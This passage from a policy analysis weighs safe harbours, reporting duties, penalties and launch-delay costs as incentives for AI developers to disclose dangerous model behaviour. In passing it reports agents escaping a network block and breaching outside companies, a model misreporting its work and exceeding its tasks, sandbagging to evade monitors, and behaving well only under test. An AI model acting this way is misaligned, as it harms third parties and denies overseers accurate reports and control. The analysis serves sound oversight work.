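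Lawsuits also produce information that a shield could suppress. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled records of medical malpractice claims to develop best practices. They credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance more widely available. Their report proposes an insurance market for AI agents, and its lead author works for a company that insures them and so has a commercial interest in developers remaining liable. But the example is a fair warning against full immunity, which would eliminate the claims that such a project learns from. Trout and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, a voluntary anonymised database and clearer liability together, and do not treat reporting as a substitute for lawsuits.

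The objections are therefore strongest against immunity and weakest against protecting the report itself. But judging by the earlier figures, protecting the report alone seems to do little to persuade a developer to disclose when its model has already harmed somebody.

When nobody has been hurt, there is no victim to compensate or notify, and the developer's main fear is that its report will be used in a future lawsuit to prove it knew of the danger. A rule that kept the report out of that lawsuit would remove much of this fear. If the developer would otherwise have written nothing, a future plaintiff would lose no evidence, and could still obtain the logs and the engineers' messages. The developer would lose its protection if it launched the model without fixing it, so it could not use the report to escape liability for a danger it had chosen to release.

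## Proposals for safe harbours and reporting credit for AI developers

SB 53 does not keep a developer's report out of a later lawsuit, and the main federal bills offer no credit for filing one. Researchers, policy institutes and an industry alliance have proposed schemes that would provide some of this missing protection or credit. The schemes differ over who should receive reports of dangerous model behaviour, what the developer would get for disclosing it and who would punish a developer that didn't.

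### Whom the safe harbour protects

One of the best-known AI safe harbour proposals would protect researchers rather than developers. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend outside researchers who test their models in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting such a safe harbour in March 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so a tester who finds a flaw risks losing access or facing legal action. The report also supports the safe harbour, and warns in a footnote against confusing it with protection for developers.

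A safe harbour for researchers makes it more likely that an outsider will discover dangerous behaviour, but it does not reduce what the developer stands to lose by disclosing it. It also helps only with models that outsiders can use, so it would have made no difference in the example of the agent that got round its network block a month before launch.

Brundage and colleagues mainly recommend safe harbours that protect good-faith safety research and auditing, provided the auditor follows established best practice. They are much more cautious about protecting developers, and think the case for it is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in ways that even best practice could not plausibly have prevented. They think broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. Their reasoning gives little support for protecting a developer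 whose agents escape from its own test.

An audit scheme could still include credit if a regulator reduced the penalty for a fault that an auditor found and the developer promptly disclosed and corrected. This would weaken the incentive Arlen and Kraakman described not to look for faults, and the auditor could check the correction. But if a law made audits compulsory, a condition like the EPA's would deny credit for faults found that way. Brundage and colleagues also note that existing rules contain few substantive safety standards, so auditors largely have to judge a company by its own policies. An auditor would therefore find fewer faults at a company with vague policies.

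Their proposals could do more to raise the probability of detection. They suggest bounties for whistleblowers who know that a company has withheld something important from its auditors. They also suggest accounting for a developer's computing power, which would limit how many models it could train without an auditor knowing. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

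### Reporting to government in return for protection

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early scheme for developers to report to government. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors worked. Developers would tell the government how they train and use their models, and would tell the government, independent experts and other participating developers about risks, harms and safeguards. Reports would cover near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities, even if no incident had occurred. One appendix lists incidents in which someone uses a system to get into an unauthorised network, which comes close to describing the Hugging Face breach.

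Kolt and colleagues identify four reasons a developer might hesitate to report: exposure of trade secrets, damage to its reputation, legal liability, and the fear that competitors would stay silent. Under a voluntary scheme, developers could hide their identity from competitors and outside experts, though Kolt and colleagues concede that readers might guess it from the tests described. The government would still receive the names, whereas in aviation NASA removes a pilot's name before the FAA sees the report. A developer would therefore have to rely on a legal promise from the government rather than on anonymity.

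They suggest that legislation could provide that promise through liability safe harbours for participating companies, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. They do not specify which claims the safe harbours would block or whether a victim could still sue. They would also have regulators penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting, and suggest that regulator-approved auditors could help detect it.

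Another of their ideas, which needs no legislation, is for developers to pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. If a developer has $200 million on deposit and a 5 per cent chance that a concealed event comes to light, concealment has an expected cost of $10 million from the deposit alone. The deterrent would weaken as the developer recovered its money, with the expected cost falling to $5 million once it had half the deposit back. The body holding the deposit could also promise to return it to a member that confessed late, which would give a private scheme a penalty it could waive.

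Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report at the request of California's governor and published it three months before the legislature passed SB 53. They discuss systems for reporting harm after a model's release, and note evidence that compliance is low even when reporting is mandatory, for example with adverse reactions to vaccines. They argue that such systems may work better for "common interest risks", which everyone involved wants to report, or when combined with safe harbours or other incentives.

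This suggests reserving safe harbours for risks that a developer would rather hide. Many developers would probably warn each other about a trick that makes several companies' models ignore their safeguards, because each would want the same warning in return. A developer whose model deceived its testers has no such reason to tell anyone, so safe harbours would make the most difference in such cases. But Bommasani and colleagues do not describe the safe harbour's terms, and their reporting system would miss a fault that appeared only before release.

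They would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms and widen it as reports came in. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They also suggest that a developer could be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary of the results. That would reward testing but could also excuse the developer from reporting a fault that its tests had missed.

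The legislature required developers to report and let the public report too, but left out the safe harbour. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had also favoured incentives for voluntary reports to the federal government.

Zaheed Kara's GovAI brief, written after the Hugging Face breach, covers more of the period before release. Kara would require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Serious cases would require an independent investigation. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they were made. Kara also recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage "candid, early reporting".

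Where developers already have a duty to report, a safe harbour has to reward something other than the report itself. It could limit liability for the fault that caused the event, such as the developer's failure to seal a test environment. Or it could keep the developer's frank analysis out of court while still letting plaintiffs use the basic notice of the event. Either would give the developer a reason to explain the event fully, whereas a developer under a duty alone may report only the minimum that the form requires.

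A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how large a reduction in penalties would persuade developers to report. There are so few frontier developers, though, that a regulator could learn little from a change in the number of reports. It would learn more by checking some reports against the developers' logs. Developers would also need protection that outlasted the pilot, like that of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which still protects whatever companies shared before it lapsed.

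### An industry exchange without immunity

Under the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a private body would collect confidential reports, look for recurring failures and recommend controls. It aims to help the industry learn and leaves enforcement to others. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced a draft by Hugging Face, Nvidia, the security company CrowdStrike and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group with more than 120 members. The draft invites AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud providers and independent researchers to take part. Governments could attend as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

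Its definition is more specific than most. Members would report an AI system that accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. They would also report some near misses. The draft does not excuse an operator who believed the environment was simulated. OpenAI's and Anthropic's breaches would therefore have been reportable without any debate about deception or catastrophic risk.

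A member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. It would publish preliminary findings within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. If these periods had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, a member in its position would have had to report to SAFE by 24 July. Its preliminary findings would have been due by 19 August, a week before OpenAI published its technical report.

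Members would get no immunity in return. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", and the alliance expects the security industry's habit of sharing information to be enough. Companies that share information this way are mostly describing attacks on themselves, and they have federal immunity for sharing some of the details, but a developer that reports to SAFE would often be describing its own model's attack on somebody else.

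SAFE members would also have to preserve prompts, credentials and records of what their agents did. TinyFish, a technology newsletter, quotes the draft's provision that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that plaintiffs could demand the preserved records. In the earlier example, a victim that knew of the event had a 60 per cent chance of winning $50 million if no law protected the report. The expected cost of notifying the victim would therefore be $30 million, compared with $10.2 million for concealment. A near miss costs much less to report, because there may be nobody to notify. SAFE is therefore more likely to attract reports of near misses than of successful intrusions.

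OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance in August. OpenAI has its own framework, under which researchers report misaligned behaviour to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reported that the company plans more objective criteria and is working on a way to report incidents to the US government. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CBS News that the process was a step in the right direction but still "internal and voluntary".

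### How the proposals meet the four conditions

The table scores each proposal against the four conditions of a disclosure bargain. It includes the researchers' safe harbour for comparison.

| Proposal | Reportable event | Detection | Authority able to forgive | Civil protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Broad categories, including near misses and dangerous capabilities | Approved auditors, penalties for misreporting | Not specified | Liability safe harbours, with terms left open |
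| Bommasani and colleagues | Short list of harms after release | Whistleblower protection, outside testing | Not specified | Safe harbours as one possible incentive |
| Brundage and colleagues | No list of events, since auditors check claims and practices | Audits, whistleblower bounties | Left to policymakers | For researchers and auditors, with caution about developers |
| GovAI | Near misses and incidents, including in tests and internal use | Preserved data, agent attribution, investigations | Depends on the pilot | Depends on the pilot |
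| SAFE | Specific list of unauthorised actions, some near misses | Preserved records, but membership is voluntary | None | None |
| Longpre and colleagues | Not applicable | Outside testing of public models | Not applicable | For researchers only |

Most proposals for developers do not say who could forgive a penalty. Kolt and colleagues list American bodies that might receive reports, including the government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, and the White House science office. Neither can fine a developer, so neither has a penalty to waive. The list also includes the FTC, which can impose some penalties, but Kolt and colleagues do not explain how it would reduce them for a company that reported. Bommasani and colleagues want reports to go to agencies that already have authority over the harm in question. A developer would then be reporting to an agency that could punish it, with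 no promise of leniency.

Under SAFE, a federal official attending as an observer could also pass a developer's report to prosecutors. The Justice Department might then already know about the event when the developer approached it, and would not count the disclosure as voluntary. A company that wanted federal credit would have to go to the Justice Department first, which would defeat much of the purpose of a confidential industry exchange.

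### The case for a plain duty to report

A legislature could require developers to report and heavily penalise silence, instead of offering credit for disclosure. The best argument for this is that it treats competitors alike. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to withhold information unless they know that their rivals will be similarly exposed. A duty to report can give them that assurance, at least if every developer believes that the authority will enforce it, whereas credit cannot, because each company decides separately whether to accept it.

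A duty to disclose can also make detection more likely. Bommasani and colleagues note that many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and a developer that breaks its own safety policy may not have broken any law. If the law requires disclosure, an engineer who reveals that a developer stayed silent is reporting a violation, and existing laws may protect them.

The penalty for silence would have to be large. For the developer that would owe a $1 million fine and face an even chance of paying $50 million in damages, reporting has an expected cost of $26 million. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed about $469 million to make reporting cheaper than silence. If whistleblowers raised the chance to 33 per cent, as in the earlier example of 20 employees, about $28 million would be enough. When nobody has a claim for damages, reporting costs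 only the $1 million fine, and a penalty above $19 million is enough even at 5 per cent. California's maximum of $1 million falls short in every case, while the EU's maximum for the largest developers exceeds all these figures. These sums leave out bad publicity and the cost of a delayed launch.

The vaccine evidence against mandatory reporting probably applies only weakly to AI developers. The people who fail to report vaccine reactions are often busy doctors who may not recognise them, and most have little to hide. A frontier developer has a legal department and far fewer events to consider, but it may have much more to lose by reporting.

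Kolt and colleagues raise the more serious objection that a duty to disclose test results may discourage developers from testing rigorously, and minimum testing rules would only partly prevent this.

A reporting duty with a heavy fixed penalty also gives a company that misses the deadline a reason never to report. Suppose the penalty is $500 million and executives learn of an event a month after the report was due, because the engineers had not told them. Reporting now could cost the company the full $500 million. Staying silent, with a 5 per cent chance of detection, has an expected cost of $25 million. The company would come forward only if the authority forgave at least 95 per cent of the penalty, so even a strict duty needs credit for late reports.

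Daily penalties like those in the FRONTIER Act give companies a better incentive to report late rather than stay silent, but only for a short time. A company that stayed silent for a year could owe $365 million, an expected cost of about $18 million if the chance of detection were 5 per cent. Reporting ten days late would be cheaper, at $10 million at most, but after about 18 days silence would be cheaper.

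### A duty for serious events and credit for near misses

Several writers prefer to combine reporting duties with incentives. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting systems outside AI. Bommasani and colleagues would require developers to report but let users choose whether to. GovAI would make near-miss reporting mandatory and add safe harbours. The mixed design closest to practice in other safety-critical industries requires developers to report serious events and gives them credit or protection for volunteering near misses.

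The best argument for this design is that as harm decreases, there is less reason to compel disclosure and less reason to deny protection to developers who disclose. If a model has injured people or broken into a company, the victims need to know and may need to sue, whereas a near miss has no victims. Near misses inside a developer's own network are also the hardest events to detect, so threatening to punish silence achieves little and the authority depends on the developer's willingness to report them.

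The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, makes a related argument for separate channels. It says overly broad mandatory reporting triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Its members would have to comply with those triggers, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow, but the concern is plausible. If almost any odd result might be reportable, a company's lawyers will want to review every message to another developer in case it shows that the company had already missed a reporting deadline.

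A developer that reports a near miss may have broken no rule, and so have no penalty for cooperation credit to reduce. A legislature could let a record of voluntary reports reduce the penalty in a later case. If a developer had a 2 per cent chance each year of a serious incident that would bring a $200 million fine, and regular reporting would halve the fine, the credit would be worth $2 million a year on average. That might pay for the staff who write the reports, but it would not persuade a company to reveal something that threatened much larger revenue.

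Access to other companies' reports could be a stronger reward. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute should receive information from others. If five developers each volunteered reports of four near misses a year, each would receive sixteen from the others. A company could try to gain access by filing trivial reports, so the receiver would have to judge their quality. This reward works best for risks of common interest and much less well for a fault that would embarrass only one company.

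The boundary between the two channels creates a larger problem, because the developer would usually decide which side an event fell on. In May, when OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, nobody outside the company had yet complained of any harm, so OpenAI could have called it a near miss and left it unreported. Credit could not have prompted a report, because OpenAI's leaders did not yet recognise the behaviour as important.

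A clear duty might have helped, because staff can follow a rule about unauthorised connections without judging what the connections mean. Near misses that leave a clear record like this therefore belong under the duty, as GovAI's broader version would allow. Voluntary reporting with protection suits events that require judgement, such as signs that a model is covertly sabotaging research, because an authority would learn more from an engineer's suspicion than from a lawyer's finding that nothing reportable had happened.

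## Whether a developer would disclose behaviour that threatens a launch

None of the proposed safe harbours would compensate a developer for a late launch, which may cost it far more than a fine or a lawsuit. The earlier comparison of silence with disclosure left that cost out. Let D be the cost of any delay that disclosure causes. A company that cares only about money then discloses when

(1 − c)F + qL + D < p(F + L)

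As before, F is the fine, c is the share of the fine that the authority forgives, L is the civil damages, q is the chance that disclosure leads to those damages, and p is the chance that a concealed event comes out.

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $100 million a week, but the last round of tests finds a fault, and reporting it would delay the launch by six weeks. If customers buy from a rival during those weeks, D is $600 million. If they wait and spend the same money six weeks later, the developer loses only what it could have earned on $600 million in the meantime, about $7 million at 10 per cent a year.

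The table assumes that nobody has grounds to sue, that a concealed fault has a 5 per cent chance of coming out, and that the authority forgives the whole fine if the developer reports.

| Fine | Concealing | Disclosing, sales lost | Disclosing, sales postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | $50,000 | $600m | $7m |
| $1.5bn | $75m | $600m | $7m |

Forgiving a $1 million fine, California's maximum, makes no difference whether sales are postponed or lost, because it is worth only one hour and 41 minutes of the model's sales. The European maximum for a developer with a $50 billion turnover is $1.5 billion, and forgiving at least 95.5 per cent of that can outweigh the cost of a postponement. If the sales are lost, even forgiving the whole fine is enough only when the chance of exposure is above 40 per cent.

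### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic could conclude from these figures that no disclosure bargain will work shortly before a launch:

1. Delay costs a developer more than any credit an authority can offer.
2. Rivals do not wait, so a developer that delays loses its sales and its lead for good.
3. Nobody outside the company can see the behaviour until the company releases the model.
4. The company therefore launches on time and says nothing.

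The premise about cost is sound for American fines, but $600 million is probably too high for most launches. That figure is based on sales and leaves out the cost of running the model, which might have absorbed half of them. A new model also often replaces one the company already sells. OpenAI dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, only weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra money the newer version would have brought in.

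More importantly, D covers only the delay that disclosure adds. If the developer would have spent four weeks retraining the model anyway, it loses four weeks of sales whether or not it tells anyone. If an agency then takes two weeks to examine the repair, D is the sales lost in those two weeks, or $200 million. If the developer has already decided to hold the model back for as long as the agency would want, D is zero. The sceptic's argument therefore also has to assume that a developer that kept quiet would launch the model with the fault.

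Competition largely determines whether a delayed launch loses sales or only postpones them. Anthropic's chief executive calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In a passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

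Rival developers do sometimes delay their work. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic put off training its next model. Meta also delayed one of its Muse models that year. But each company chose its own time and terms, so none could count on the others to do the same. Anthropic also kept selling new products. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, lists releases on 22 September and 9 November.

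Amodei argues that caution can also benefit a company. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Anthropic's shares also rose 8 per cent on news of the delay, according to the Financial Times, as cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). However, Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Both recruits and investors were responding to a company that looked careful, and they might respond differently to one that admitted its new model deceived its testers.

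The premise that outsiders cannot see the behaviour is weaker after launch. In the earlier example of a hidden test result, the chance that the concealment came out rose from 3 per cent before release to 13 per cent afterwards. The chance of discovery also depends heavily on the fault. Customers will soon notice an agent that ignores their instructions, but are unlikely to notice one that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

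### What developers did in 2026

The best-documented launch and delay decisions of 2026 show when developers chose to disclose what they had found.

| Finding or decision | When the developer disclosed it | Who learned of it | Whose choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra might have Critical hacking ability | 27 days before launch | Axios and the public | OpenAI's |
| GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor | On launch day | The public | OpenAI's |
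| GPT-6.1 Astra misreports its work and exceeds its instructions | After OpenAI had dropped the launch | The Wall Street Journal | OpenAI's, at least in part |
| Anthropic's next model will start training late | After Anthropic had decided on the delay | Investors, then the public | Securities law's, then Anthropic's |

OpenAI moved fastest on Astra's hacking ability. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, reserves the Critical level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the previous night it had concluded it could not rule out Astra having reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and promised to have government agencies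 test the model.

The company accepted delays, extra computing and limits on the release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for its newest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold, and estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and limited the most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

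OpenAI said it slowed the release of Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities. This is good evidence against the claim that developers always hide findings that threaten a launch, but it has limits. Hacking ability is partly a selling point, so the disclosure also advertised the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's framework required the slowdown. California can fine a developer that breaks its published framework, so OpenAI was not wholly free to carry on as before. It did not have to give the reason, but it did so less than three weeks after admitting its part in the Hugging Face breach.

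GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test, because the problem was the model's conduct and the launch was only weeks away. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes internal tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the October launch, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained why. It is unclear whether OpenAI approached the newspaper or the newspaper found out first. Either way, OpenAI had already cancelled the launch, so discussing the problem publicly did not delay it.

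OpenAI evidently did not need an authority to tell it to hold back a faulty model. It also had a commercial reason to do so, since customers do not want an agent that misreports its own work. Jain told the Journal that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That leaves open whether its staff could keep using GPT-6.1 Astra.

On the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed a fault that customers would have had trouble noticing. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection. OpenAI noted that these results came largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. A company bent on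 hiding faults would have left the fault out. But OpenAI released the model anyway, so it did not have to choose between disclosing the fault and launching.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first long stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. The announcement disclosed no fault, and Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the delays costly.

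According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October listed a delay of more than a month among its risk factors. A company can be liable for a misleading prospectus, so securities law seems to have prompted this disclosure 35 days before Amodei chose to publicise the delay. The blog also objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin.

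Other evidence supports the sceptic. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed on 18 September, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May. A company can also change its own rules before a launch. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without first defining its next safety level in the detail it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that it had replaced its 2023 policy in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the short term.

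The decisions in the table show that developers do not always launch on time and say nothing. They do not show that a developer would report a fault to an authority that might impose a longer delay than the developer wanted, because in each case the company set the length of the delay itself.

### An agency that can stop the model

Under several bills before Congress, the department that receives incident reports could also halt a model. A developer that reported to it would give it evidence for a stop order. If the department blocked one in ten reported models for 45 days each, and a block cost the developer $100 million a week, each block would cost about $643 million. Every report would then carry an expected cost of about $64 million before any fine. Nobody can waive that cost in advance, because the department cannot promise to leave a dangerous model on the market.

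Amodei's proposals would further increase what a developer risks by disclosing. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises principles under which an authority could follow a clear procedure to halt training and internal use as well as release. A report about an internal model could then lead the authority to stop the developer's research.

A report has little value if nobody can act on it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports go to an agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit. If a developer reported that its model could help a novice make a pathogen and no official could delay the release, the report would protect nobody.

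A stop power can also encourage disclosure, because a developer that conceals a fault risks a block too. Suppose concealment has a 13 per cent chance of being discovered, and the department blocks the model whenever it is. Silence then has an expected cost of about $84 million, more than the $64 million for reporting. Leaving fines and damages aside, the power encourages reporting as long as a block is less likely after a report than after silence.

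The department can meet that condition for minor faults, because it would seldom need to block a launch over them, but not for the worst ones. If a fault is so serious that a report would certainly lead to a block, reporting costs the developer $643 million, while silence still costs $84 million. The power to block launches therefore deters the reports that the department most needs, unless it can find such faults by itself.

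Court review would make a block less arbitrary, but it matters whether the review comes before or after the block. Anthropic's draft bill would make the Commerce Department go to court first, so the developer could presumably keep selling in the meantime. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering the opposite order in September, in which the government would block the release and the company could then challenge the decision in court. Even a developer that won would probably lose sales while the court deliberated.

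Congress could also separate the two jobs, as aviation does, by having one body receive reports and another hold the power to stop a launch. The first body would pass on only the reports that met a published standard of danger. The most serious faults would still reach the second body, so the separation would mainly protect reports of moderate faults.

### Making the delay independent of the report

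The American AI Security Act's 30-day review before release would cost the example developer about $430 million if it lost those 30 days of sales, whatever it reported. A developer that reported a fault on the first day and repaired it within the month would lose nothing more by reporting, so D would be zero. But the review could be extended by 30 days, and if half of all reports led to an extension, D would be about $215 million.

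The bill lets a developer release its model if the government misses its deadline, according to MeriTalk. This limits the delay, but it also gives a developer a reason to wait until the 29th day to disclose a serious fault, when it is too late for anybody to examine it. The review period should therefore start only when the developer has handed over all its test results. The voluntary 30-day scheme in President Trump's June order has none of these effects, because a developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

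Arnold and Llerena relay a suggestion from METR to separate reports from launches. If developers reported at regular intervals, they would have less reason to rush their assessments before a release. A fault found in February would go into the spring report even if the developer planned to launch in autumn and might have repaired the fault well before then. This works poorly for faults found in the last round of tests, because an authority might not learn of them until after the launch.

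If every competitor has to wait as long as the developer that reported, customers have nowhere else to go. Sales the developer would have lost are only postponed, and D falls from $600 million to about $7 million. Amodei has proposed a common wait for a different purpose, in which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself. A similar rule could apply to launches, but developers could not safely arrange it among themselves, because competitors that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law.

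Delaying rivals too would punish them for another company's fault. It could also tempt a developer that had fallen behind to report a danger that might affect everyone, to slow the leaders down. An agency could reduce both problems by delaying each rival only until that rival had run the same test on its own model. Foreign developers outside the rule would gain ground, though Amodei estimates that a six-week delay would seldom let Chinese companies catch up.

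An agency could promise not to block a model over a fault that the developer had reported and repaired. The promise depends on being able to tell whether the repair worked, which is hard, as the case of GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. Yet in the supply-chain simulations that AISI reported later that month, Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

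The tests differed, so both results may be right. But an agency relying on OpenAI's test would have accepted a repair that did not work against another kind of attack. Outsiders would also have to test the repair, which would add some delay. The promise could cover stop orders without covering civil suits. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as arguing that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect a company from liability.

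**A penalty for launching with a concealed finding** would raise the cost of silence without changing D. With a 13 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be about $4.6 billion to outweigh $600 million in lost sales, but only about $54 million to outweigh a $7 million postponement. The European maximum of $1.5 billion is enough for the second but not the first. A penalty would therefore work much better alongside a common delay, which turns lost sales into postponed ones.

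Prosecutors would also have to prove that the company knew about the fault. A law could help them by requiring an executive to sign a list of unresolved findings before each launch. Leaving a fault off the list would be a false statement, and an engineer who read the list would know what was missing. OpenAI's launch-day admission that Astra was harder to monitor resembles an entry on such a list. The requirement need not delay a launch, but it would need to come with minimum testing rules, because otherwise it would give developers another reason not to look for faults.

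### Faults that are quick, slow or impossible to repair

A developer might plausibly disclose a fault it can repair in days. If an agent got round a network block and engineers closed the gap in three days, the delay would cost at most $43 million, and nothing if the schedule had any slack. The developer would make that repair anyway. It would mainly fear that an agency might hold the model for longer or that a plaintiff might later use the report. A promise not to block repaired models and a rule keeping the report out of court would remove most of that fear. The developer would still need a reason to report, because the fault would probably go undiscovered otherwise, but modest credit or a simple reporting duty might be enough.

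A fault that needs retraining is a harder case, because nobody knows how long the work will take. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would investigate what had made that model worse while continuing to refine it. The same training that taught the model to push through obstacles may have made it more likely to exceed its permissions, so removing the fault could also remove an improvement that OpenAI wanted to sell. A developer might give up a launch over such a fault if its customers would notice it. Otherwise, it has hundreds of millions of dollars at stake and little to fear from staying silent. Credit will not change that decision, but a fixed review period, a common delay and a large penalty for concealment might, if the government could impose all of them.

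Credit is more useful for such a fault once the developer has decided to delay the launch, because D is then zero. An authority could offer credit for a full account of which change in training caused the behaviour and what removed it. Other developers would learn more from that account than from the news of a cancelled launch.

A stop order might have no end date if there is no known fix. A year's delay would cost the example developer $5.2 billion if it lost that year's sales, more than three times the $1.5 billion fine. For the most advanced systems, the wait could be much longer. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI. No authority could offer enough credit to offset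 losses on that scale, so a developer that expected a permanent block would have a strong financial reason not to disclose.

An agency could reduce what a developer risks by disclosing if it ordered limits on a model before it considered a ban. OpenAI released Astra while restricting its strongest hacking functions. If similar limits cost the example developer a tenth of its sales, it would lose $520 million in a year. That loss would far exceed any likely credit, but a developer might prefer limits it could plan for to the risk of a ban if the behaviour were exposed later. Some faults, such as a tendency to deceive overseers, may not be confined to one function that a developer could switch off.

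For these faults, the authority would have to rely on people who could find them without the developer's report. Amodei wants the law to require independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Evaluators would replace the developer's report only if the law let them show the authority the evidence the developer had redacted.
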